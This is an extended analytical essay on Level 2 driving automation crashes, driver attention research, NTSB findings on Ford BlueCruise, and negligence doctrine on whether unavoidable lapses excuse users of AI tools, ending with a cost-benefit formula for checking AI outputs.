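Wang and Zhou's study is one of the few large studies of Level 2 takeovers in everyday driving. They collected 16,446 twenty-second clips from 364 drivers, recorded by openpilot, a driver-assistance system that can also record while a car's factory system is in control. About two-thirds of the clips show factory systems in control. Wang and Zhou set aside planned manoeuvres, such as turns, and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or continued to follow another car.

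The researchers timed everything from the moment the automation disengaged, because there was no takeover request to measure from. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had already begun to act by then, typically less than a tenth of a second earlier. In many of these cases, the driver's braking or steering probably switched the system off.

The danger often grew after the driver had taken control. Wang and Zhou tracked time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed:

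TTC = s / c

where s is the gap between them and c is the speed at which it is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision bottomed out about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Half of the conflicts took more than about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter were still unresolved after five.

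The drivers did not necessarily brake badly. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, time to collision starts to rise only when the driver brakes harder than c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. If a 50-metre gap is closing at 20 metres per second, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds, and the driver would have to brake at 8 m/s², close to the limit of most cars, to raise it immediately. Braking at 6 m/s² lets it fall to about 2.4 seconds before it recovers, but still avoids the collision with 17 metres to spare. Even a good response takes time to work, and a driver who first touches the brake when a crash is two seconds away may not be able to prevent it.

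Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases and found that the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead in 323 of them. In 97 of those, the video clearly showed a vehicle that was missing from the car's recorded signals, or appeared there late or inconsistently. The recordings do not show which component was responsible. These cases resemble the one in San Antonio, except that the driver took over.

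The main limitation of the data is that every clip contains a takeover, so the study can show how drivers respond after they notice a problem, but not how often they fail to notice one. Many of the recordings came from volunteers in the openpilot community, who may know more than most drivers about what such systems can miss.

### How attention changes over a month

Researchers have to film drivers for weeks to find out how often they stop watching. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, did this in two studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes both.

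In the first study, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system steered and controlled the speed but required hands on the wheel. The volunteers ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it.

The change over the month was less consistent. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, divided the volunteers into groups of ten, ten and nine because Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The first two groups were more distracted in the second fortnight than the first, as one would expect if they were growing complacent. The third group did not get worse, but only because it was highly distracted from the start. Its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist.

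The third group had the latest software, but its updated attention reminders did not solve the problem. The researchers had also recruited this group differently, choosing people who often drove on highways. Reagan and colleagues suggest that these drivers spent more time on roads where the system worked well and so became distracted sooner. With only nine people, and with both the software and the type of driver changed, the study cannot separate the two effects.

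The second study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored attention only through a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, the car displayed a reminder, then gave louder warnings, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

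Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to respond before the warnings escalated, usually by nudging the wheel. They also looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often in the seconds around each reminder.

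The reminders changed what drivers did, and escalations fell, but drivers mainly learned to nudge the wheel, which is not the same as watching the road. The number of reminders overstates the problem, because about half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so averages over the 14 drivers may depend heavily on one or two people.

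Neither study can show how many crashes the distraction caused. The NTSB cites a separate IIHS study of older Nissan and BMW models, which found that cars with partial automation did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. Distraction may have offset a safety benefit from the automation, or there may have been little benefit to begin with.

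These cars are also old for this technology. Newer systems monitor drivers more closely but also steer for longer without interruption. The NTSB cites evidence that drivers do other things considerably more with later systems than with earlier ones from the same manufacturer. A much larger study may help. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a plan to study more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The study will examine whether people deliberately switch the automation on when they want to do something else or are getting drowsy. The project page still listed no results in July 2026.

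### The San Antonio crash

The Ford's driver in San Antonio had experience with the car. He had bought it new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. He was about half an hour into a drive home to Houston, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. Police saw no signs of intoxication, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view from 1,300 feet (396 metres), about 12 seconds away at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Chevrolet that swerved around it was probably at least five seconds ahead of the Ford, so it did not keep the Honda hidden until the last moment. By the estimate above, a driver with the average takeover time could have started to respond about 4.6 seconds before impact and still have stopped. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the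 average comes from drivers who had been asked to take over.

The car's camera recorded where he was looking in the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

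The car travelled about 167 metres in this time, 134 of them while he was looking at the screen. The driver monitoring system still classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

It did so because of how Ford had defined distraction. The system issued its first alert only when a driver had looked away continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second look at the road restarted the count. The longest look away in the table is 1.6 seconds. Under this rule, a driver could spend 4.8 of every 5 seconds looking at the screen and never receive an alert.

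The system had detected two longer lapses and alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away, although the first long look must have begun slightly before that period. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may have believed it, since he had looked up repeatedly.

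The San Antonio driver's last few looks at the screen were each shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA recommends as a maximum when manufacturers design in-car displays. In a simulator study of ordinary driving that the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds avoided every hazard, while those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds responded more slowly and crashed more often. Most of his looks at the screen lasted between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds, but he looked back at the road too briefly for it to be much use.

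How much a person can see in so short a look depends on what they expect. The NTSB describes experiments in which people recognised road hazards from less than half a second of video when half the clips contained one. When only 1% did, people missed 57% of the hazards. A driver on a quiet interstate at night has little reason to expect a stopped car, and must also judge whether the shape ahead is moving, which takes longer than detecting that something is there.

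The car's cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle at that speed, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect that generation of its automatic emergency braking to respond to one at high speed in the dark. The driver was therefore, in effect, the only safeguard. The Honda should not have been stopped there, and its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

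### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who had been standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who had been getting out of his car.

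This driver, aged 23, had been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre and thought cannabis might have worsened her impairment. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. She was also driving 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone.

The monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds, this time with high confidence. But a picture its camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone there. The system consistently classified him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sat on the steering column facing the driver, so it could not see what was between his eyes and the road.

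The NTSB had no access to her phone and could not interview her, so her phone use is an inference, though a strong one. She had received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. Holding the phone in her line of sight to the road would have prevented another alert.

Her speed greatly reduced her margin for stopping. Despite a curve and a rise in the road, the line of sight to the Elantra was at least 160 metres. A driver with the average takeover time would have needed about 144 metres to stop from 71 mph, but only 79 from the 45 mph limit. However, that line of sight assumes no traffic was in the way, and a car that had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before may have blocked her view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time at least to begin an evasive manoeuvre.

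Ford's design contributed to the speeding. The car had a feature that could match its speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise worked without it, and the driver could set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. BlueCruise also allowed hands-free driving in the work zone because the lanes were still wide enough to meet its requirements.

Two crashes cannot show how dangerous BlueCruise is overall. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers had covered more than a billion hands-free miles with the system by autumn 2026. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents involving partial automation to NHTSA, three of them fatal crashes. These figures do not give a reliable crash rate, because they cover different periods and the NTSB believes that such crashes are underreported. Ford learned of the San Antonio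 crash only from the driver's post on an online forum. The next version of BlueCruise will also need a supervising driver, according to Levin in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB compared Ford's monitoring with the standards of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety.

| | BlueCruise in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's criteria |
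|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added together | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Classified as looking at the road | Detected |

It recommended that Ford change the monitoring in its new cars to add up short distractions, to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and to time alerts so that drivers look away as briefly as possible. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car capable of Level 2 driving.

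The stricter criteria might not have saved the Honda's driver, who had already returned to the screen after two alerts. A three-second limit would have brought the second alert forward by at least two seconds, to ten seconds or more before impact. The effect of the rule on repeated looks depends on whether he looked at the road for two full seconds between his two long lapses, which the car's data do not show. If he didn't, he would have reached the ten-second total by the time of the second alert. If he did, the count would have restarted, and a further warning might have come too late or not at all.

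Beyond monitoring, the NTSB recommended that Ford limit speeding and keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is engaged, since drivers could switch the braking off. It asked NHTSA to make manufacturers record data about partial automation and receive automatic notice of serious crashes. It asked the US Department of Transportation to write guidelines for such systems, and repeated an earlier call for alcohol detection in all new vehicles. The NTSB has no power to enforce these recommendations.

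It also gave Ford some credit for having BlueCruise watch the driver's eyes instead of relying only on the steering wheel, and for limiting hands-free mode to approved highways. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, so its monitoring weaknesses were probably not the worst on the market.

### Chosen distraction and unavoidable decline

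According to the NTSB, drivers may disengage from driving unintentionally, as when their minds wander because they have too little to do, or through intentional misuse, such as texting or watching videos. Only unintentional disengagement resembles the vigilance decrement, in which people who are trying to watch get worse at it.

The Philadelphia case is mostly about the driver's choices. She chose to drink before driving and to travel at more than 70 mph in a work zone, and she probably chose to use her phone. The limits of human attention do not explain these choices, although alcohol may have impaired the later ones.

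The San Antonio case is harder to classify. Following directions is a normal part of driving, and the car displayed them on a screen that takes the driver's eyes off the road. No single look in the last five seconds was reckless. But the driver's eyes were on the screen for four of those seconds, and two alerts in half a minute had warned him that he was looking away too much. There is no sign that he was trying to watch the road and failing, and he could have looked up for longer.

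It is also uncertain how far the automation was to blame. The driver declined to be interviewed, so the NTSB inferred from his behaviour and his familiarity with the car that overreliance led to his distraction. Drivers also look at navigation screens when they are steering themselves. The Volvo study makes it more plausible that BlueCruise encouraged his distraction, but it cannot show what he would have done without it.

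Many drivers in the month-long studies probably fall in between. They chose to pick up their phones, but did so more readily as uneventful miles accumulated, and may not have noticed the change. Some may also have misunderstood the risk. In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, owners of three makes of partly automated car believed it was safer to do other things while the system was on than while driving manually. Depending on the make, 12% to 52% were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. A driver who believes this can still watch the road, but sees less reason to.

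Eye-tracking data can help to separate these cases by showing, for example, that a driver spent four seconds out of five looking at a screen, but they cannot show whether a driver who faced the road was thinking about it. Someone who had tried to concentrate but drifted into a daydream could have left the same record as the Philadelphia driver, with five seconds of looking through the windscreen and no alert.

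## Does inability excuse a lapse of care?

A driver who crashes while facing the road and thinking about something else may honestly say that he could not help it. The research on attention gives him some support, and his lawyer could turn it into a short argument:

1. Reasonable care requires only what an ordinary person can do.
2. An ordinary person cannot reliably sustain the attention that supervising an AI tool takes.
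3. So a user who fails to sustain it has not been negligent.

Htin similarly argues that a regulator who requires people to oversee AI when they cannot do so reliably is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". Htin would place the main duties on the deployer and the developer instead.

Judges have rejected versions of the opening claim for nearly two centuries. It still sounds like common sense, since nobody would call a driver careless for failing to see through a lorry.

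### People who cannot meet the standard

Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, recounts what may be the first case decided on a theory of negligence, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). The defendant had stacked his hay in a way that made it likely to catch fire by itself. His neighbour warned him several times, and he replied that he "would chance it". The hay caught fire and the neighbour's cottages burned down. The defendant argued that he should not be liable for a lack of intelligence, and that the only test should be whether he had honestly used his best judgment. The court rejected this test as too subjective.

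Courts have since applied the same reasoning to learner drivers. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal judged a learner by the standard of a qualified driver, even though the man she injured was teaching her to drive. She had hit a lamp post and broken his kneecap. She was liable for half of his damages, according to vLex's *Hinkson v Holder*, a later case in which both sides relied on the decision. PolyU's note on the case, *Nettleship v Weston*, extends the rule to junior and student health practitioners, who must reach the minimum competence that a patient's safety requires.

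The fullest defence of the rule is in the High Court of Australia's *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). An inexperienced driver had injured the passenger who was supervising him, and the damages came to more than 9.5 million Australian dollars. Under an earlier decision, a learner owed such a supervisor only the care of an inexperienced driver. The court abandoned that lower standard. Chief Justice Gleeson noted that the four judges who had tried to apply it in this case had reached four different results. He wrote that drivers differ in age, skill, health, sobriety and alertness, and that some of these may change in the same driver over a short time, so a standard that followed them all would be infinitely variable.

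Gleeson's list includes alertness, which counts against a driver who daydreams. But these cases concern people who fell short of what most others can do. The learner had to meet a standard that licensed drivers meet every day, so the court could enforce it without making nearly everyone liable. The supervisor of an AI tool has a different objection, that even licensed drivers and qualified doctors cannot meet the required standard.

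### Drivers struck by sudden illness

Courts excuse some drivers who are incapacitated without warning, though they have set different limits on this excuse. *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980) concerned a motorist who had a stroke and did not realise that he was unfit to drive. The judge said that such a driver escapes liability only if his actions were wholly beyond his control, and that he is liable if he kept some control, however imperfect, and drove badly.

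The Court of Appeal was more generous in *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1997). A lorry driver had crashed into a shop because a tumour upset his blood sugar. He did not know he had the tumour, although he had been in two minor incidents earlier that day. The court found no breach of duty. Lord Justice Leggatt compared him with a reasonably competent driver unaware of having such a condition, and said that a standard which ignored the condition would impose strict liability.

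The High Court of Ireland considered both tests in *Counihan v. Bus Atha Cliath- Dublin Bus & Anor* (2005). A tour bus drifted across several lanes, mounted the pavement and seriously injured a married couple. The driver had blacked out from a heart-rhythm disorder that had shown no earlier signs. Another motorist thought the bus had straightened up briefly as he drew alongside, so the couple argued that the driver must have kept some control. The judge found that the driver was completely unconscious when the bus left the road, and so was not liable on either test. He added that he thought *Mansfield* was closer to the principles of negligence.

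Being unaware of an illness does not always excuse a lapse of care. In *Dunnage v Randall*, a man with undiagnosed paranoid schizophrenia set himself on fire and burned his nephew. The Court of Appeal applied the ordinary objective standard and found him liable (Orchard, *Liability in negligence of the mentally ill*, 2016). According to Clyde & Co's *Duty of Care* (2015), the only exception is for a condition that entirely eliminates responsibility. The court's examples included a sleepwalker and a man whose knife hand is held by someone else.

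None of these drivers was merely inattentive. The case closest to mere inattention is a criminal one, *A-G Ref (No 2 of 1992)*. A lorry driver had run into vehicles parked on the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. He argued that long journeys on straight, flat roads had put him into a state called "driving without awareness", which a law report in The Independent described as trance-like, with reduced or imperfect awareness. The jury acquitted him, but the Court of Appeal then ruled that the defence should not have gone to the jury, because a driver in that state has not totally lost voluntary control. The defence's own expert had accepted that such a driver can still steer and will usually regain awareness when something significant happens.

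A lawyer for the daydreaming driver would rely on *Mansfield*, which treats civil claims separately from criminal ones and does not require a total loss of control. The lawyer could argue that he too was, in one sense, unaware of his condition, because people do not usually notice that their minds have wandered until their attention returns. I doubt this would work, because a competent driver knows that people daydream on motorways, whereas he may well have no idea that he has a tumour. If courts extended the excuse to daydreaming, little would remain of the duty to keep a proper lookout.

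### Lapses that nobody can wholly avoid

Grady had identified a better analogy in 1988. As Selbst summarises it, negligence law requires "perfect compliance" with reasonable precautions. A careful driver who forgets just once to check the blind spot before changing lanes is liable for the crash that follows, however good their record.

Nobody has a perfect record. Suppose that a driver has to make 60,000 such checks in a year and forgets only one in 10,000. She will forget about six times, and her chance of getting through the year without forgetting once is

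0.9999^60,000 ≈ 0.0025

or one in 400. She could have made any one of the checks, but she could not realistically have made them all. Most of her six lapses will harm nobody, and she will pay for the one that does.

Economists use the term "pockets of strict liability" for places within negligence law where people are liable even though no care they were capable of would have prevented the injury. The objective standard creates one such pocket for inept people. Steven Shavell's example is archery, which is in effect an ultrahazardous activity for someone who is hopeless at it, so it makes sense to hold that person strictly liable. *Strict Liability in Negligence* (Abraham, 2011) argues that these pockets suggest negligence law is also influenced by the practical aims that openly support strict liability. If so, the pockets show that a user may have to pay for a lapse, but they are poor evidence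 that the user did anything blameworthy.

The requirement of perfect compliance also has exceptions. *Mindlessness and Nondurable Precautions* replies to the view that courts ignore the burden of remembering, and argues that the common law lets juries find that reasonable people can forget. Grady himself wrote in 2019 that American courts increasingly let juries forgive lapses, even when a surgeon has left a sponge inside a patient. Juries may still refuse to forgive them.

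Selbst replies that we tolerate these pockets because they are exceptions, and that AI may make them the rule. If a tool demands more attention than the average person can sustain, lapses by careful people are no longer just occasional bad luck. He noted in 2020 that some car makers were planning to skip Level 3 because of the handover problem, and inferred that this problem might become the main cause of accidents in Level 3 cars.

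This is a serious objection, but it assumes that lapses are exceptional now. Cooter and Porat (2014), in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, believe that lapses already cause most negligent injuries. If they are right, drivers have lived with this supposed exception for as long as there have been cars. AI changes how much a person can do to prevent lapses. A driver who steers can keep them rare with ordinary effort, but the driver of a partly automated car has to stay attentive while she has nothing to do.

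The common-carrier rule is little help to those who would demand extraordinary attention, because even carriers owed only as much care as was practicable.

### A defence for reasonable lapses

Cooter and Porat proposed to deal with unavoidable lapses directly. They give the example of a motorist driving without cruise control on the long, straight road from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The limit is 70 mph and he aims for 65, but his speed wanders, and he has an accident at 73 that he would have avoided at 70. He chose to aim for 65, to glance at the speedometer now and then, and perhaps to stop for coffee, but he did not choose to drive at 73.

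They call the care that directly affects the accident, such as the actual speed, first-order precaution (x₁). Whatever makes a lapse less likely or less harmful, such as sleep, practice, concentration or a lower target speed, is second-order precaution (x₂). If x₁\* and x₂\* are the levels that the law requires, the usual rule makes the driver liable for the resulting harm whenever

x₁ < x₁\*

With a "lapse defence", he would escape liability if he could also show that

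x₂ ≥ x₂\*

Courts have rarely accepted inability as an excuse for a driver's lapse of care. In one exception, *Plowman v. Digatono*, a Minnesota policeman hit the car in front of him while hanging up his radio microphone, and the appeals court let the jury excuse his momentary lapse.

The usual rule exists partly because a court can often establish how fast a car was going but can seldom tell how hard the driver was trying. Cooter and Porat answer that people would keep records of their precautions if those records could protect them from liability. Cars with driver monitoring already collect part of this evidence. A court could learn from a log that a driver took a break after two hours and triggered no attention alerts, but not what he was thinking about.

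But their economic argument favours doctors more than drivers. A lapse defence makes an activity cheaper for the people who do it. They think this is desirable when the activity mostly benefits others, as medicine does, but undesirable when it endangers them, as driving does.

### What the attention research can prove

The claim that people cannot sustain attention is also weaker than it seems. Mackworth's observers missed more signals as the watch went on, but they still detected some. Some trained pilots and baggage screeners showed little or no decline. Drivers also vary widely in how long they take to resume control from automation, so an average cannot show that a particular driver was unable to look up at a particular moment.

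The word "reliably" makes it easy to confuse two different claims. Almost certainly, no driver can supervise a car for a year without a lapse. But this does not show that a particular driver could not have avoided a particular lapse, which he would need to show to claim that he had no choice.

Htin overextends the evidence on vigilance. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Htin describes this as an example of the vigilance decrement, because a disengaged brain seeks stimulation. Boredom may explain why the show was tempting, but people can resist temptation. The decrement Mackworth found was in observers who got worse at a task while still trying to do it.

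A more defensible version of the claim is that sustained attention is possible but very tiring. The Hand formula can count that fatigue as part of the burden of taking care. But the driver can always switch the system off, so however exhausting it is to supervise the car, the burden of driving with ordinary care cannot exceed the inconvenience of steering it himself. Drivers who steer also lapse, but steering keeps their eyes on the road more of the time.

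A radiologist has no such easy alternative. If she stops using a good AI tool, she may read fewer scans and find fewer cancers, and much of the harm will fall on her patients.

### Fault before the lapse

Even someone who could not have avoided the lapse may have been careless earlier. Chief Justice Gleeson observed that a person may be so incompetent that taking the wheel is itself negligent. Cooter and Porat give the example of a driver who swerves into another car to avoid a child. Swerving may have been reasonable, but he is liable for neglecting his brakes if that is why he had to swerve.

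Judges already look for earlier fault in the illness cases. Before excusing the Dublin bus driver, the Irish court asked whether he had had any warning symptoms and whether a reasonable test would have found the disorder. The same question arises when a driver falls asleep. In a criminal appeal reported in Queensland Judgments, the jury could convict a driver of dangerous driving only if satisfied that he had not fallen asleep "momentarily and without warning". A driver who has been fighting to keep his eyes open has had a warning. This matters in practice because, according to RoSPA's *Driver health*, fatigue may be a factor in up to 20% of road collisions.

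For users of AI tools, the earlier choice might be switching the system on, using it when tired, or accepting more work than anyone could check. But if switching on a partly automated car were negligent merely because drivers' attention tends to lapse, every owner would be negligent every time they used the system. Htin calls this a "constructive breach", and courts would be right to avoid it when the product is lawful and the owner is using it as intended. The fault has to be something more specific, such as leaving the system on after repeated attention alerts.

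It also matters whether the choice was informed. Nearly everyone knows that minds wander, but a new owner may not know that an easy drive makes this more likely. He may believe that the automation makes it safer to do other things, as some owners in the IIHS survey did. An owner also cannot weigh the hazards the car does not respond to if the maker has not disclosed them. An alert changes his position because he then has notice that his attention is failing on this drive. The San Antonio driver received two alerts in the last half minute.

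The choice must also have been reasonably free. A private motorist can turn the system off and lose only convenience, but a nurse whose hospital has built the software into every prescription cannot, and her only alternative may be to refuse to work. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors under an unreasonable workload from automation bias for much the same reason. Someone who knows the workload is unsafe can still be expected to say so, but it would be harsh to treat a junior employee's silence as consent to the risk.

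### Three drivers

In a hypothetical case, three drivers are each travelling at 120 km/h in a Level 2 car that does not react to a stopped vehicle ahead. Three radiologists are each reading mammograms with an AI tool that fails to flag a visible tumour.

| | Driver | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted by choice | Is typing a message on a phone | Answers messages and clears unflagged scans without looking at them |
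| Attention has drifted | Has watched the road for forty minutes but is now thinking about something else | Has looked at every scan for forty minutes but no longer takes in what they show |
| Attentive but short of time | Can see the stopped vehicle only 1.5 seconds before impact | Has fifteen seconds for each scan |

The driver on the phone gains almost nothing from the argument. He could have put the phone down, and he can say at most that miles of uneventful driving made it easier to pick up. That may be a reason for the car's maker to share the cost, but it does not make typing at 120 km/h reasonable. His better defence is causation. If the stopped vehicle came into view only 1.5 seconds before impact, he might have hit it even if he had been watching the road.

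With an average takeover time, even the attentive driver could not brake soon enough to avoid the vehicle. The car covers the 50 metres in 1.5 seconds, so at the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, she would hit the vehicle before doing anything. At the much faster average of 1.14 seconds from the manufacturers' reports, she would have only 12 metres left to brake and would hit it at about 114 km/h. Steering might save her if the next lane were empty, but she would have almost no time to check.

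A reasonable driver in her position would have crashed too, so she has not fallen below the standard and needs no special excuse for human weakness. Many American courts also recognise a sudden emergency doctrine, under which a person with no time to think is not negligent for failing to choose what later looks like the best response. The doctrine does not protect people who created the emergency. If she had so little warning because the car in front swerved at the last moment, she must have been following less than two seconds behind it, and a court could fairly ask whether she chose to follow that closely.

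The driver whose mind has wandered is the hard case. Suppose a stopped vehicle was in plain view for twelve seconds, and the driver had slept well, received no alerts and never taken his eyes off the road.

There are good reasons to excuse him. He did not choose to stop paying attention, and he could not correct the lapse until he noticed it. Steering would have helped keep his mind on the road, but the car did it for him, while he remained responsible for the one hazard it could not handle. Its maker could have foreseen that thousands of ordinary drivers would lose attention in the same way. If he is negligent, so is nearly everyone who uses the system for long enough, and calling him negligent means little more than that he was unlucky.

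The person in the stopped vehicle, however, had no say in any of this. If the driver is excused, she may have to prove that the car was defective or go without compensation. The Irish judge in the bus case was troubled by that outcome, noting that people injured by uninsured or even unidentified drivers could recover compensation in Ireland, while the couple on the pavement, who had done nothing wrong, could not. The daydreaming driver enjoyed the convenience of the system and could have steered for himself. Excusing him would also treat him better than a driver in an ordinary car, who would be liable for the same twelve seconds of inattention. Holding him liable would not mean judging him a bad person, and an insurer would usually pay the damages.

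The case for making the driver of the automated car pay compensation seems stronger than the case for excusing him. The comparison with an ordinary driver is particularly hard to rebut, because an excuse that applied only to automated cars would reward people for choosing to do less. The case for excusing him is much better as an argument against punishing him, or for making the manufacturer pay a share. It would also be stronger if he could not have turned the system off.

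### Three radiologists

The radiologist who clears scans without looking at them is no more excused than the driver on the phone. She shows weak automation bias, in that she never consulted the evidence in front of her, though nothing prevented her. That would change only if the hospital had decided that the tool could clear scans alone, because looking would then no longer be her job.

A radiologist whose attention has drifted is less able to claim inability than a driver in the same position, because she can stop reading a scan, rest and start again. In one of the vigilance experiments, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. Such pauses would add 10% to her reading time. If an AI tool had cut the workload by 44%, as in the earlier MASAI analyses, the total would rise from 56% of the original to about 62%, so most of the saving would remain.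 A laboratory task may be a poor guide to mammography, but the added time is small enough that a hospital should at least try the pauses.

The radiologist has other arguments that the driver lacks. Her patients benefit from the tool, so they could be worse off if she went back to reading images without it. A claimant must also show that her reading fell below the standard of a competent radiologist, and competent radiologists miss some visible tumours.

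The answer may depend largely on how the miss happened. Cooter and Porat found that American courts tend to be more forgiving of a doctor's errors of judgment than of lapses in carrying out a task. They estimate that about 80% of 191,082 malpractice claims from 1991 to 2005 were for faulty execution, although this could mean that doctors have more such lapses. The radiologist made a judgment if she saw a shadow and thought it harmless, but had a lapse if she looked straight at it without noticing it. The scan and her report would be the same in either case, and she may not know which happened.

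Grady's distinction between a bad plan and a single failure to carry out a good one is easier to apply. A surgeon who never counts sponges has a bad plan, but miscounting once is a lapse. A radiology department that schedules four hours of unbroken reading also has a bad plan, and this can be proved from its timetable without reconstructing what the radiologist was thinking.

Unlike the attentive driver's 1.5 seconds, the attentive radiologist's fifteen seconds per scan resulted from someone's decision about how many scans she would read. If fifteen seconds is too short for a competent reading, that decision was careless, and blame depends on who made it. A junior doctor alone on a night shift, with patients waiting and no power to change the list, is to blame for little beyond failing to report the problem. A senior partner who takes on the same list because the practice earns a fee for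 every scan chose the time limit and cannot use it as an excuse.

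## Reasonable reliance: how much checking is owed

Reasonable reliance means relying on a tool only as far as a reasonable person in the user's position would. How far that is depends on what the user knew, or should have known, about how often the tool is wrong in similar cases, how much harm an error would do and how hard the error would be to find. Even a radiologist with enough time for every scan has to decide how much of that time to spend checking an AI tool, because reading each scan as though the tool did not exist would save her no work, and never looking would leave her patients entirely dependent on it.

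The user has three decisions to make:

- whether to use the tool for this kind of work
- whether to check a particular output before acting on it
- whether to override that output

A person can get one of these right and another wrong. A lawyer may sensibly use a chatbot to look for relevant cases, then carelessly file its answer without reading the cases. A doctor may check an AI diagnosis thoroughly and still reject it carelessly.

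### A formula for checking

The Hand formula applies to checking as it does to any other precaution. But a check prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the check reveals this, so the user ought to check when

C < p × d × L

where C is the cost of the check, p the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that checking catches the error, and L the loss if nobody catches it.

Suppose a lawyer uses an AI tool to draft a contract clause. The tool gets 2% of such clauses wrong, a wrong clause costs the client $50,000, and a review costs $100 of the lawyer's time. If the review catches 60% of errors, it prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.60 × $50,000 = $600, and the lawyer ought to do it. But if the clause concerns foreign tax law that the lawyer hardly knows, the review might catch only 5% of errors. Its expected benefit is then $50, which is less than its $100 cost, so under the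 formula the lawyer need not do it.

The lawyer can't send out the foreign clause unreviewed, because the formula applies to every available check, not just the most convenient one. A foreign specialist who charged $400 and caught 90% of errors would prevent $900 of expected loss, so the lawyer ought to hire one. If no specialist were available, the lawyer would have to reconsider using the tool for such clauses.

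Checking also has a less obvious cost, which is that the reviewer may reject a clause that was right. If f is the chance that a check leads the user to override a correct output, and M is the loss when this happens, the user ought to check when

C + (1 − p) × f × M < p × d × L

Suppose that the lawyer wrongly rewrites 2% of the good clauses, and that each mistake costs the client $50,000. The expected loss is 0.98 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $980. Adding the $100 cost of the review brings the total to $1,080, well above the $600 benefit, so the client would be better off without the review. The loss is this large because good clauses outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. At these stakes, the review is worthwhile only if the lawyer spoils fewer than about 1% of the good clauses.

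Wrongly rejecting an output often costs much less than wrongly accepting one. If a wrong rejection only caused a delay worth $2,000, the total cost of the review would be about $139, and the lawyer ought to do it. When users doubt an output, they can often keep the cost of a wrong rejection this low by getting a second opinion or running another test before overriding the output.

### When something looks wrong

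In the formula, p is the chance that this particular output is wrong, so it depends on what the user can see. For example, the foreign clause may seem to contradict a letter in the client's file. Suppose half of all wrong clauses show such a conflict, but only 5% of right ones do. Out of 10,000 clauses, 200 are wrong and 100 of those show a conflict, as do 490 of the 9,800 right ones. A clause that shows a conflict is therefore wrong in 100 cases out of 590, or about 17%.

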